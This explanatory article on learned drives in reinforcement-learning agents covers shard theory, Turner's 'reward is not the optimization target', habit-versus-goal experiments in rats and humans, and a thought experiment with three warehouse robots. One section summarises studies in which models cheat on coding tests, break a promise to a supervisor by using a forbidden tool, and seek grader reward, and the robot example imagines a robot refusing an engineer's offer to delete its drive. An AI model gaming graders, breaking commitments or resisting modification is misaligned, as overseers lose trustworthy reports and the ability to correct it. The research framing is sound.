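# Context-specific learned drives in capable agents, and whether they can be treated as instrumental sub-goals

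## Reward, planning, and means and ends

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems, called agents, by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, and the training process scores its behaviour with a number called the reward. The process then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play chess and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models that converse and write software.

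An agent's habits depend on the situations in which it learned. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where keys open chests and opening a chest earns a reward. It will probably learn to pursue keys. In a new maze with twenty keys and one chest, it may keep collecting keys long after it has the one it needs. This tendency is a learned drive. Training builds such a drive in some contexts, and cues from those contexts, here the sight of a key, trigger it. The simplest kind is a heuristic, a rule that takes little computation and links a feature of the situation to an action.

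An agent that can think ahead could in principle notice that the surplus keys are useless and leave them on the floor. People who study AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend) disagree about whether capable agents can treat all their learned drives this way, as means to drop when they stop serving an end. Their arguments rely on a few ideas from reinforcement learning and decision theory.

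### What reward does to a policy

The policy is the learned mapping from what an agent perceives to what it does. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. A common family of training methods, known as policy gradient methods, changes the weights after each action by roughly this amount:

change in weights = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

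Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. G is the total reward that followed the action, and α is a small constant that sets the learning speed. A larger reward moves the weights further towards repeating the action, and a negative one moves them away from it. Reward thus multiplies a change to the network's weights. The network need not perceive the reward, and the formula does not require it to aim at reward.

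*Reward is not the optimization target*, an influential argument by the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022), describes a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Those thoughts were mostly about the friends, the nearby shop and the slice on the plate. Few were about reward, so the person becomes more drawn to pizza and company but gains no particular interest in reward itself.

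Turner's second example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The button presses strengthen the robot's routines for recognising and grabbing trash. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it has no obvious motive to seize the button, because thinking about the button never led to a press.

The original essay described the mechanism more simply, saying that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew that as a general claim in November 2022 because an update can also create new computations. The revised wording is that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and this dependence on the situation makes drives context-specific.

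### Reward and value

Reward is what the agent receives now. The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The symbol E stands for the expected, or average, value. The terms r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards on successive steps, starting with the next one. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

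The agent in the maze gets a reward of 10 for opening a chest, and γ = 0.9. It needs three steps to pick up the key, walk to the chest and open it, and only the last step earns a reward. Before the first step, the value of its situation is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

| Situation | Reward on the next step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Key within reach | 0 | 8.1 |
| Key in hand, away from the chest | 0 | 9 |
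| At the chest with the key | 10 | 10 |

Picking up the key brings no reward, but it leads to a state worth 9. A sensible agent chooses actions by their value, because the action with the highest immediate reward may lead to a low-value state. The environment or the trainer supplies the reward directly, but the agent must estimate value from experience, and the estimate holds only for the kind of world in which the agent formed it.

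### Stored tendencies and predicted consequences

An agent can choose its actions in two ways. In model-free control, it relies on action tendencies or value estimates learned from past reward. In model-based control, it uses a model of the environment to predict the result of each action, then picks the action with the best predicted result. The part of the agent that does this is called the planner. Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed action.

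An agent that plans and an agent that relies on stored responses can behave identically. The online essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* gives the example of two tic-tac-toe players. One works out its best move from the rules by considering every reply. The other looks up the position in a giant table that lists the right move for each. Both make the same moves. But if the rules change, the first player can adapt as soon as it knows the new ones, while the second still has the old table.

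In the maze, the second kind of adjustment can be slow. A standard learning rule moves the stored value of each state part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the chests are now empty, and each update closes half the gap. On the first run the agent finds nothing, and its estimate for standing at the chest falls from 10 to 5. The estimate for holding the key does not fall until the second run, because it depends on the estimate for the chest. The estimate for having a key within reach stays at 8.1 until the third run, when it drops to about 7.1. A planner whose model included the empty chests would give the key a value of zero before taking a step.

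Planning is not the better method in general, because search takes time and computing power, and a plan based on a wrong model can be worse than a good habit. Many systems therefore combine the two. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches through possible continuations but judges the positions it reaches with a learned estimate of value. An agent with both a planner and drives also needs a process, called arbitration, to decide which of them controls the next action.

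### Means and ends

The usual terms for what a planner plans for come from moral philosophy, and many alignment researchers use them as the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined them in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). An instrumental value is something an agent wants strictly because of what it expects to follow. A man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia; if he expected it to kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. A terminal value is something the agent wants without reference to further consequences, such as the sister's survival. Similarly, an agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and it pursues an instrumental goal, or sub-goal, only because, and only as long as, it expects that goal to serve a further one.

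As Yudkowsky points out, the verbal definition has a flaw. The man would not save his sister if her recovery caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, so even her survival seems to depend on consequences. Yudkowsky's remedy is to keep two quantities apart. Utility belongs to complete outcomes, black holes included. Expected utility belongs to actions, and the agent calculates it from the utilities:

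EU(action) = sum over outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

If the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and penicillin raises her chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9, then giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3, so the agent gives it.

Instrumental values do not appear in this calculation, because each action leads straight to an outcome. They appear once the agent represents the steps in between. If some state B reliably leads to C, however the agent arrives at B, then an agent that wants C can save effort by aiming for B first. Yudkowsky describes an instrumental value as "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans", which the agent should discard wherever B does not lead to C. For example, someone who wants to drive to the shop wants to get into the car, but would not rip the door off with a steam shovel to do so. Instrumental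 values also change as soon as the relevant beliefs do. Someone about to drive to the shop for chocolate puts the car keys down on hearing on the radio that the shop has none.

There is a further difference, which matters for anyone who tries to tally up what an agent has achieved. Terminal values can go into a total, at least when each attaches to a separate part of the outcome. Instrumental values cannot, because each one is a forecast of the same later good. In the maze, the three situations have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, which come to 27.1, although the whole run yields a single reward of 10. The sum counts one chest three times. (A training process that pays the agent for the key as though it were the chest makes a related mistake.)

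Calling reward the terminal goal and everything with value instrumental fairly describes the problem the designer has set. It may not describe the agent well, because the agent has whatever goals and drives the updates produced. Yudkowsky also grants that the human mind does not keep means and ends as separate as the formula does. People use the word "want" for both, and often cannot say which of their values depend on others.

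### Whether reward becomes a goal

Turner expects that training will not normally produce "reward optimizers", agents that have reward as a terminal goal. Turner's test for such an agent is whether it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans who mostly want other things. Selection for reward is also equally selection for whatever always accompanies it. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent keeps trying every option, which real agents don't do. For example, a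 person who never tries cocaine never learns to pursue it, however rewarding it would have been.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods. The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks its argument fails even for those methods. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), Gwern imagines a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it even if the reward moves to the right lever after training has stopped. A second network has memory and receives a record of its past rewards, and the same method trains it while the reward moves back and forth. After a few failures this network switches levers without further training, so a model-free method has produced a policy that keeps track of where the reward is.

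The example refutes any claim that such training can only produce fixed habits. It is less clear that the second network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is the entire task, so seeking reward and doing the task always lead to the same action.

Planning makes the objection stronger. An agent that chooses actions by the reward it predicts is pursuing reward by construction. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches over all possible futures for the most reward. Seth Herd, who studied dopamine as a cognitive neuroscientist, argues in the same discussion that smarter agents of this type will pursue reward more strictly. Herd admits that people are an awkward case, because they plan but still sacrifice themselves for others, and most say they would refuse a machine that fed them perfect experiences. Herd's explanation is that people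 do optimise for reward, but badly.

Language models complicate the 2022 essay's argument because they are trained on a great deal of text, some of it about reward and AI training, before any reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has, which the essay did not take into account and Turner has since conceded.

There is now some evidence that this happens. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; in the other, the preferences are reversed.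 The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that the task required. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader during training.

Cheating on a test is weaker evidence of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of this research, notes that a model may have a narrow habit of marking difficult software tests as "skip" without considering what the grader would reward. But cheating and reward-seeking can occur together. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) describes two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, trained on coding tasks that allowed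 cheating. After this training, both cheated in new kinds of environment and sought reward more than before, but showed essentially no broader misconduct.

These results count against a confident reading of Turner's thesis, but they do not settle whether any model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval as an end from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective. In their account, reward-seeking can also vary with context. A model might follow rough rules about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and think about graders only on tasks that resemble its training. If so, following the grader may itself be a learned drive, much like going after keys.

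The same uncertainty applies to learned drives in general, and it leaves three questions. Why does a drive persist in an agent that can plan and can see that the drive is no longer useful? Is the drive a sub-goal, a terminal goal, or something that fits neither definition? And when should an agent trust a drive instead of working out the consequences from scratch?

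## What a learned drive is and how it differs from a sub-goal or a terminal goal

A learned drive, such as the pull towards keys in the maze, pushes an agent towards some act or outcome when a cue is present. The chests explain why training produced the drive, but they are not part of it. The drive works the same way whether or not the agent knows that keys open chests.

Unlike a drive, a sub-goal depends on such beliefs. A terminal goal does not depend on them either, so it is easier to confuse with a drive. But a planner applies a terminal goal to every outcome it considers, in any situation, while a drive has influence only when something triggers it.

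### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of learned drives that was first of all a theory of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, uses friendship as its example. A friend's smile activates the brain's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or the idea of telling a joke. Researchers call this strengthening credit assignment. Repeated events like this leave the person with a lasting pull towards the friend's company, which is active in some situations and dormant in others. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard.

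The definition also covers artificial networks. *Shard Theory*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, defines a shard as a computation in a neural network that steers behaviour when the context activates it. A shard may be as simple as a heuristic, but a large network may contain far more intelligent ones.

The alignment writer Thane Ruthenis gives a more formal version in *Value Formation*. The agent in this model has a world-model, a web of variables that represent things in its surroundings and how they affect one another. The agent observes some of the variables and infers the rest. A heuristic is then a function from part of the world-model to actions:

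h: W → A

W stands for the few variables the heuristic takes as input, and A for the actions it recommends. The function does not represent the reward that caused training to produce it, and Ruthenis calls the heuristic a mindless tendency.

Each heuristic also has an activation strength, a number that measures how strongly it influences the agent in the current situation. When two heuristics favor incompatible actions, the agent follows the stronger one. Different heuristics can have different ranges of strength. If a robot's drive to recharge ranges from 0 to 10 and its drive to stop for people ranges from 30 to 500, the robot will stop for people however low its battery is.

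An observer can often summarize a heuristic as a target value for one variable. The heuristic pushes the variable towards that value, and pushes harder the further away it is. For the recharging drive, the variable is the battery level and the target is a full battery, so the push gets stronger as the battery drains. Training may have built this drive because charged robots deliver more packages, but the drive responds only to the battery level. Ruthenis makes the same point about chess. A heuristic for winning at chess computes a move from the position on the board in the same way, whatever the agent's reason for wanting to win.

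This summary depends on Ruthenis's explicit assumption that heuristics form around things a person could name, such as a battery or a spider. If they do not, an agent may have drives for which nobody can write down a target.

### From reflexes to targets for a planner

Drives differ in how much they leave for the rest of the agent to work out. A reflex leaves almost nothing, because it ties a cue directly to a movement. A habit can cover a longer routine and respond to a whole setting, but it still specifies what to do. More elaborate drives specify a result and leave the rest of the agent to work out how to achieve it.

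Pope and Turner trace this development in a baby that likes juice. The baby grabs a pouch it can see, tastes the juice, and becomes more likely to grab the next one. In *Shard Theory*, which compares the theory with findings from psychology and neuroscience, Rishika (2024) recounts how the baby later learns to move around to find the pouch and to model where it might be. If the baby turns round because it believes the juice is behind it, its drive is responding to its world-model as well as to what it sees.

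Once the baby can plan, its drive toward juice can work through the planner. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. The drive, which they call a shard, does no planning itself. When active, it influences the planner in ways that have made plans for getting juice more likely in the past, for instance by bringing a memory of juice to mind.

In Ruthenis's model, the planner is a search procedure that takes the current world-model and desired values for some of its variables, and returns actions. A drive may set those values, as when pain makes a person think only about how to stop it. It may also bias the search, so that a frightened person doesn't consider any plan that involves the feared thing. Or it may override the planner's output, as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat.

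While a drive is setting the planner's target, it looks much like a terminal goal, because the agent may pursue the target ingeniously and for no further reason. The difference shows when the cue is missing. Someone who craves crisps when they see a packet may cross a crowded room to reach one, yet never think of crisps while writing a shopping list. Someone who values crisps for their own sake puts them on the list even with no packet in sight.

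### Whether shard theory adds anything

The AI researcher Richard Ngo complains that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. Many machine-learning researchers already assume that neural networks are sets of heuristics, and Ngo thinks shard theory mostly restates this assumption. He thinks a bolder version would be useful, one that describes how heuristics combine into larger units, and those into still larger ones, with each level more goal-directed than the one below. Marvin Minsky described intelligence similarly in *The Society of Mind*. Pope and Turner, however, deny that shards are full agents, and estimate that most of them optimise only as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Ngo thinks they neglect the most interesting question, which is how a rational agent could emerge from such parts.

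A more sympathetic critic also finds that the theory explains little about how rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" develop into shards that have beliefs and bargain with one another.

Turner answers that shard theory differs from the older assumption. People who speak of heuristics usually imagine many separate, shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory concerns rules that interlock and how intelligence develops from them. Turner had also written about how rational agents might emerge, but concedes that a substantial gap remains, and reports getting stuck and burning out before moving past introductory material. Turner also stopped because of a lack of evidence that real networks develop several situation-dependent shards, but later found some evidence in a network trained to solve mazes.

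Another objection comes from twin studies, which indicate that political attitudes and some biases are partly heritable. This seems to conflict with the claim that people learn their values from crude inborn rewards. Turner replies that genes can affect how a brain learns without specifying what it learns. Mathematical skill seems to be heritable too, although evolution is unlikely to have encoded mathematics in the genome. The objection has little force for artificial networks, since engineers usually start training them from random weights.

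Ngo's complaint is fair when applied to the definition of a shard. Almost any learned behaviour satisfies that definition, so it predicts very little on its own. The category is useful only if drives behave differently from sub-goals and terminal goals. An invented example shows where to look for the difference.

### Three warehouse robots

Three robots carry packages around a warehouse. Each one leaves its route and drives to the charger when its battery gauge falls to half, so an observer cannot tell them apart.

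The drive robot makes the detour because robots that charged at half battery earned more reward in training. Its planner aims at deliveries, but a battery reading of one half triggers the detour before the planner compares any alternatives.

The sub-goal robot's only terminal goal is to make deliveries, and it calculates whether to charge. A detour to charge takes the time of 2 deliveries. If the robot carries on without charging, it has a 30% chance of running flat, which would mean 20 fewer deliveries. The expected loss from carrying on is 0.3 × 20 = 6 deliveries, which is more than the 2 lost to the detour, so the detour is the better choice.

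The terminal-goal robot values delivering packages and also values a full battery for its own sake. It trades one off against the other, and charging happens to outweigh delivery once the battery is down to half.

Now suppose the engineers change one thing at a time and tell the robots about it.

| Change | Drive robot | Sub-goal robot | Terminal-goal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging becomes wireless | Keeps visiting the charger | Stops | Stops |
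| Deliveries end for good | Keeps visiting the charger | Stops | Keeps visiting the charger |
| The charger moves | Goes to the old spot, or makes the trip at any distance | Recalculates | Weighs the longer trip against a fuller battery |
| An engineer offers to delete the detour | Its drive has no bearing on the answer | Accepts if deliveries will not suffer | Refuses unless its battery stays full |

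Coils under the floor now charge the battery wirelessly, filling it within minutes wherever the robot is. The gauge still dips to half after heavy lifting, and the drive robot goes to the charger each time. The sub-goal robot stops going, because it can no longer run flat and a detour would lose it 2 deliveries and save none. The terminal-goal robot stops as well, because visiting the charger was only ever its means to a full battery. If the coils kept every gauge above half, the drive robot would stop too, but only because the cue was missing, and it would still have the drive the next time the gauge fell.

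When deliveries end, the sub-goal robot has no more use for its battery and lets it run down. It would keep charging if it expected deliveries to resume, so the engineers must make sure it believes they are over. The terminal-goal robot charges more often than before, since nothing else competes for its time. The drive robot stands idle while its battery slowly drains, and goes to the charger when the battery is half empty.

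Moving the charger shows what kind of drive the drive robot has. If training stored a series of turns, the robot ends up in an empty bay. If the drive gives the planner the target of being at the charger, the planner finds the new route, and the robot goes there at half battery however long the trip is. The sub-goal robot takes the length of the trip into account. If the detour now means 8 missed deliveries, more than the expected loss of 6, it keeps working past half battery and charges later, when the risk of running flat has grown.

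If an engineer offers to delete the detour, the sub-goal robot refuses in the original warehouse, where it would run flat more often without the detour, and accepts once the coils are in place. The terminal-goal robot would give up the detour in exchange for another way to keep its battery full, because a full battery is its goal. In the drive robot, the drive responds to a low gauge, so the engineer's offer doesn't trigger it. The planner therefore judges the offer by its effect on deliveries, much as the sub-goal robot does. A more elaborate drive that responded to the thought of an empty battery might make the robot resist the offer.

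The first two changes together distinguish all three robots, though neither does so alone. Wireless charging sets the drive robot apart from the other two, and an end to deliveries sets the sub-goal robot apart. But the two changes can't distinguish the drive robot from one that valued the visit to the charger itself, with or without a full battery, because both robots would keep visiting after either change.

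### The same tests in rats

Experimental psychologists use both of these tests on animals. An end to deliveries corresponds to outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the result of an action worthless, though the action can still produce it. Wireless charging corresponds to contingency degradation, in which the result is still valuable but no longer depends on the action.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second food whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever food in one group and to the free food in the other. When the rats were returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the lever food pressed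 less than those with an aversion to the free food.

The comparison group had also acquired a food aversion, and a later check confirmed that it was about as strong, so a general loss of appetite could not explain the difference. The lever delivered nothing during the test, a procedure psychologists call extinction. If it had delivered the bad food, a rat with only a stored tendency to press could have changed its behaviour after a few mouthfuls. With no food to taste, the rat had to combine what it knew about the lever with what it now felt about the food. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, an animal adjusts in this test only if it knows what the action produces and can judge that product by its current needs. The rats did adjust, which shows that they were treating the lever press as a means to the food.

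In 1982 Adams reported that this sensitivity depends on the amount of training. Rats pressed a lever less once its food had lost its value if they had been trained moderately, but kept pressing if they had been trained extensively. De Wit and colleagues define a habit by this persistence, which they attribute to the surroundings having come to trigger the response directly. The lever press is thus something like a sub-goal at first and becomes a learned drive with extensive training.

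Long training does not always have this effect, even in rats. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes animals that pressed a single lever for alcohol. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less when given free access to alcohol before a test, which should reduce the desire for more. Some rats had become less sensitive to this devaluation over time and others more sensitive. The reward schedule may be part of the reason the rats still responded to devaluation. They worked on a ratio schedule, where more presses bring more reward. Animals become insensitive to devaluation more readily on interval schedules, where a reward becomes available only after some time has passed and extra presses gain little.

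Researchers can also give the devaluation test to an artificial learner. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) describes a simulated animal that trains for 1 to 40 sessions. The value of consuming the food then changes from 1 to −1, and the score is the change in how often the animal presses. After 25 training sessions, it still pressed less once the food had lost its value. In another version, the researchers stopped all learning before the test. Stopping learning is easier in software, and it rules out quick relearning of the habit, as extinction does for rats.

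### Attempts to create habits in people

For years, only one experiment had shown in people that repetition turns means into habits. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days of training kept pressing for it.

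De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016 and did not find the effect in any of them. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, with either 6 or 99 practice trials. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist's electrodes in full view. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the wrist still connected, and longer practice made no significant difference. The results were similar in a second experiment, which used loud noises instead of shocks and up to 96 trials per signal, and in a game where some coins lost their value after either 32 or 160 repetitions.

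The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, repeated the snack study. In New York, the three-day group had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, yet both groups adjusted equally well.

Later replications of the snack study also found no effect of longer training, but the teams who ran them drew a different conclusion. Most of their participants had failed to adjust after either one day or three, so the teams suggested that a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of them still wanted the food. Participants didn't have to eat their winnings during the test, so someone who felt full could still collect snacks to eat later. That person would be like a robot that charges as a sub-goal and keeps charging because it expects deliveries to resume.

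Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money, and devalued one outcome by making it a loss. Among the 107 students in their analysis, longer training again had no effect, and most students now adjusted their behaviour. Persistence was more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of the earlier data showed a similar pattern, with more persistence where the devaluation had worked less well. These results make the one-day-habit explanation hard to defend. They also show a general weakness of the test, which is that persistence is evidence of a drive only if the outcome has lost its value for that individual.

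Contingency degradation avoids this problem because the reward stays desirable. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, measured how far a reward depends on a response as

ΔP = P(reward | response) − P(reward | no response)

For the warehouse robots, with a full battery as the reward, ΔP is 1 − 0 = 1 when only the charger works and 1 − 1 = 0 once the coils are on. In the first experiment, 50 students learned that pressing a key brought coins with probability 0.6 and that waiting brought none. They practised with one symbol on the screen in 24 two-minute blocks and with another in 6. Then waiting began to bring coins with probability 0.9, so ΔP fell from 0.6 to −0.3 and pressing became a mistake. The share of one-second windows in which students pressed the key fell from about 90% to 38% for the heavily practised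 symbol and from 88% to 36% for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

Longer training outside the laboratory has given a more positive result. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), by Gera, Barak and Schonberg, describes a phone game that people could open whenever they liked to dig for gold worth real money. Opening it cost a little gold. Some players saw a notice on day 3, and others on day 10, that their warehouse was full, so any more gold that day would be worthless. In the fitted statistical model, players with short training then opened the game about 12% as often as on the day before, compared with about 23% and 28% for the two groups with longer training.

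Most of the behaviour still disappeared in every group. An index of how much each individual adjusted also did not differ between short and long training, so the evidence for a shift towards habit is suggestive at best.

These results favour the view that a capable planner can drop a trained response when it stops being useful, but they do not show that the response has gone. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave the habitual response when they had to answer very quickly, but answered correctly when they had more time. The habit was still there, and deliberation was overriding it. The tasks were also artificial, and most lasted no more than a few days. They test whether people keep pressing a key, so they provide little evidence about drives that give a planner its targets.

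### When a means becomes an end

Philosophers and psychologists have long known that people can come to want something for its own sake that they first wanted only as a means. John Stuart Mill gives money and virtue as examples in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*. Mill observes that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People at first want it for what it buys, but through long association with those things they come to desire it for itself, often intensely. Virtue may also start as a means to happiness and become part of happiness for the person who loves it.

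Mill needed the last step because he also held that people desire only happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objects that this is a plain contradiction. If people desire money for itself, pleasure is not the only thing they desire. Calling money a part of happiness does not help, since coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings. Moore's objection weakens Mill's hedonism but does not challenge his observation that people desire money for itself.

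The psychologist Gordon Allport based a theory of motivation on this observation. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but become independent of them. One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker and no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. In Allport's view, the history of the longing explains how it began and does not show that it still serves a hidden purpose.

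Functional autonomy in this sense covers both learned drives and terminal goals, because each can outlive the purpose that gave rise to it. The robot tests help to separate them. Suppose a government cancels its currency. If a miser loses interest in the old notes, he wanted them only for what they would buy. If he still schemes to acquire them, they have become a terminal goal. If he only picks up a worthless coin by reflex when he sees one on the pavement, he has a learned drive. Allport's sailor seems closer to the miser who still schemes, because he longs for the sea even in a bank, far from the cues of his earlier life.

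### Goals as power relations

Ngo doubts that any goal is terminal in the strict sense, and compares goals to genes. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, are so important that they hardly ever change, and other genes evolve to fit around them. The chlorophyll genes persist because they came first and much else now depends on them, so replacing them would break too many other things. Calling them terminal and the rest instrumental would lead to some correct predictions, but it would wrongly imply that producing chlorophyll is an end in itself.

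Ngo suggests that human values develop in a similar way. People begin with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies. Ngo would describe the result by asking which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, rather than by sorting them into means and ends.

One reply to Ngo is that some goals are plainly terminal. A person may eat spinach only because they believe it is healthy, and stop when they learn otherwise. The same person may love chocolate without any supporting belief, and even while thinking they should eat less sugar. The wish for spinach is mistaken if the belief about nutrition is false, but the love of chocolate can't be mistaken in this way because it doesn't depend on such a belief.

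Other replies challenge Ngo's account of how values grow. Many people work for years at jobs they never come to love, so strategies do not regularly become values. Values also do not always start as strategies, since some people love an activity the first time they try it. Another respondent compares sub-goals to employees, most of whom lose their jobs when they stop being useful, though a few become so entrenched that management cannot remove them.

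The chocolate reply shows that the distinction is real in clear cases, and Ngo's scheme works better for unclear ones. The two can be partly reconciled, because devaluation can measure how much power one goal has over another. The more power the first goal has, the more removing its value should reduce pursuit of the second. In the phone game, the gold's value controlled most of the players' visits, though apparently fewer of them after longer training. For the sub-goal robot, deliveries have complete power over the detour. In the terminal-goal robot, deliveries and a full battery compete, and neither serves the other. The drive robot does not fit the division into means and ends, because it makes the detour without regard for deliveries but does not have a full battery as a goal either.

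## Why learned drives persist once an agent can plan

The warehouse robot with a drive keeps visiting the charger after the floor coils have made the trip pointless, although its planner could work out that each trip means two fewer deliveries. If training has ended, the weights no longer change, so the drive stays unless the agent finds a way to suppress it. But a drive can also survive while training continues to push the agent towards more reward. Several explanations for this exist, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

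### Knowledge that the planner lacks

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis argues that an agent's older drives will persist when a planner first develops, because they contain knowledge that the planner cannot use. On this view, training will not aim the planner directly at reward and let the drives disappear, although it could in principle.

The argument starts with an agent whose drives already earn it at least half of the available reward. Each drive reflects a regularity in the environment, namely that a certain action in a certain situation tends to lead to more reward. The agent has learned this regularity only as a tendency to act, and its world-model does not contain it. The planner searches only the world-model, so if it were in sole control, the agent could not use anything the drives encode. Ruthenis also assumes that training is greedy, meaning that it makes small changes that improve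 performance almost immediately and will not make the agent worse first in order to make it better later.

Suppose, for illustration, that the drives alone earn 50% of the possible reward, and the drives together with a weak planner earn 60%. The planner alone would earn 30% at first, and 90% once it had relearned what the drives contained. A far-sighted designer might remove the drives and accept the initial fall from 60% to 30%, but a greedy process would not, because every step toward removing them makes the agent worse in the short term.

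Ruthenis gives the example of someone resting at night in an unfamiliar forest who hears crunching nearby and is suddenly on guard, without knowing why. The drive responds to a combination of darkness, a strange place and a certain kind of sound. A camper who explicitly knew the rule behind the drive could pitch the tent away from a noisy waterfall to hear an animal coming, or teach it to a child. A camper with only the drive could do neither, because planning the trip at home does not trigger it.

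In a reply to the essay, Turner calls its reliance on what selection would favour "sketchy", and adds that a drive reflects what happened to earn reward in the agent's past, which need not hold in general. The first objection is more serious. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, estimates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score, then changes all the weights at once. It does not compare an agent that has drives with one that lacks them and keep the better one, so an argument about which design a training process would choose can go wrong. Ruthenis answers that the argument was meant to concern only which small changes would help an agent in its present state.

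If a drive favors a good action that the planner would have missed, a policy gradient update strengthens the drive. Training therefore tends to preserve a drive for as long as it leads to reward that the planner cannot get without it. This effect does not preserve a drive if the planner already has the knowledge the drive encodes.

This mechanism stops preserving drives once the knowledge they encode reaches the world-model. Ruthenis expects a capable planner to study the agent's drives and record what it finds, and thinks that unlimited training would turn the drives into passive entries in the world-model. Ruthenis also proposes that engineers could force the change by deleting the drives as soon as a planner forms, accepting a weaker agent for a while, and letting the planner rebuild the lost skills. That would require a way to distinguish the drives from the world-model inside a network,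 which Ruthenis lists as a research priority.

### Why a simple policy survives beside a costly one

A drive may last even when the planner knows everything the drive encodes, because the drive is simpler. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* using description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. A policy of always going to the kitchen has a shorter description than a policy of going to whichever room the latest instruction names.

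Their agent has two policies. The default policy, π₀, is under pressure to stay simple. The control policy, π, can be more complex, and it chooses the actual action. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy. L(π|π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from the default, and λ sets the weight of both penalties against reward. The best trade-off is for the default policy to encode what the agent does most often, and for the control policy to depart from it only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

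Moskovitz and colleagues built both policies as neural networks of the same size, with the same inputs, and trained them together. In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two locations the agent had to walk to, and one location came up more often. The default network learned to ignore the cue. With both networks active, the agent still reached the rarer location from every starting point, but when the researchers disabled the control network, it headed for the more common location regardless of the cue.

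The same division of labour appeared in the Stroop task, where a person sees a colour word printed in coloured ink and must either read the word or name the ink. The default network attended only to the word. The two policies diverged most, and the agent responded most slowly, when the task was to name the ink and the word named a different colour. People are also slowest in this case. Given a choice between blocks of trials, the agent preferred those with fewer such conflicts. This preference for situations in which its default was right would also make the default's failures rarer.

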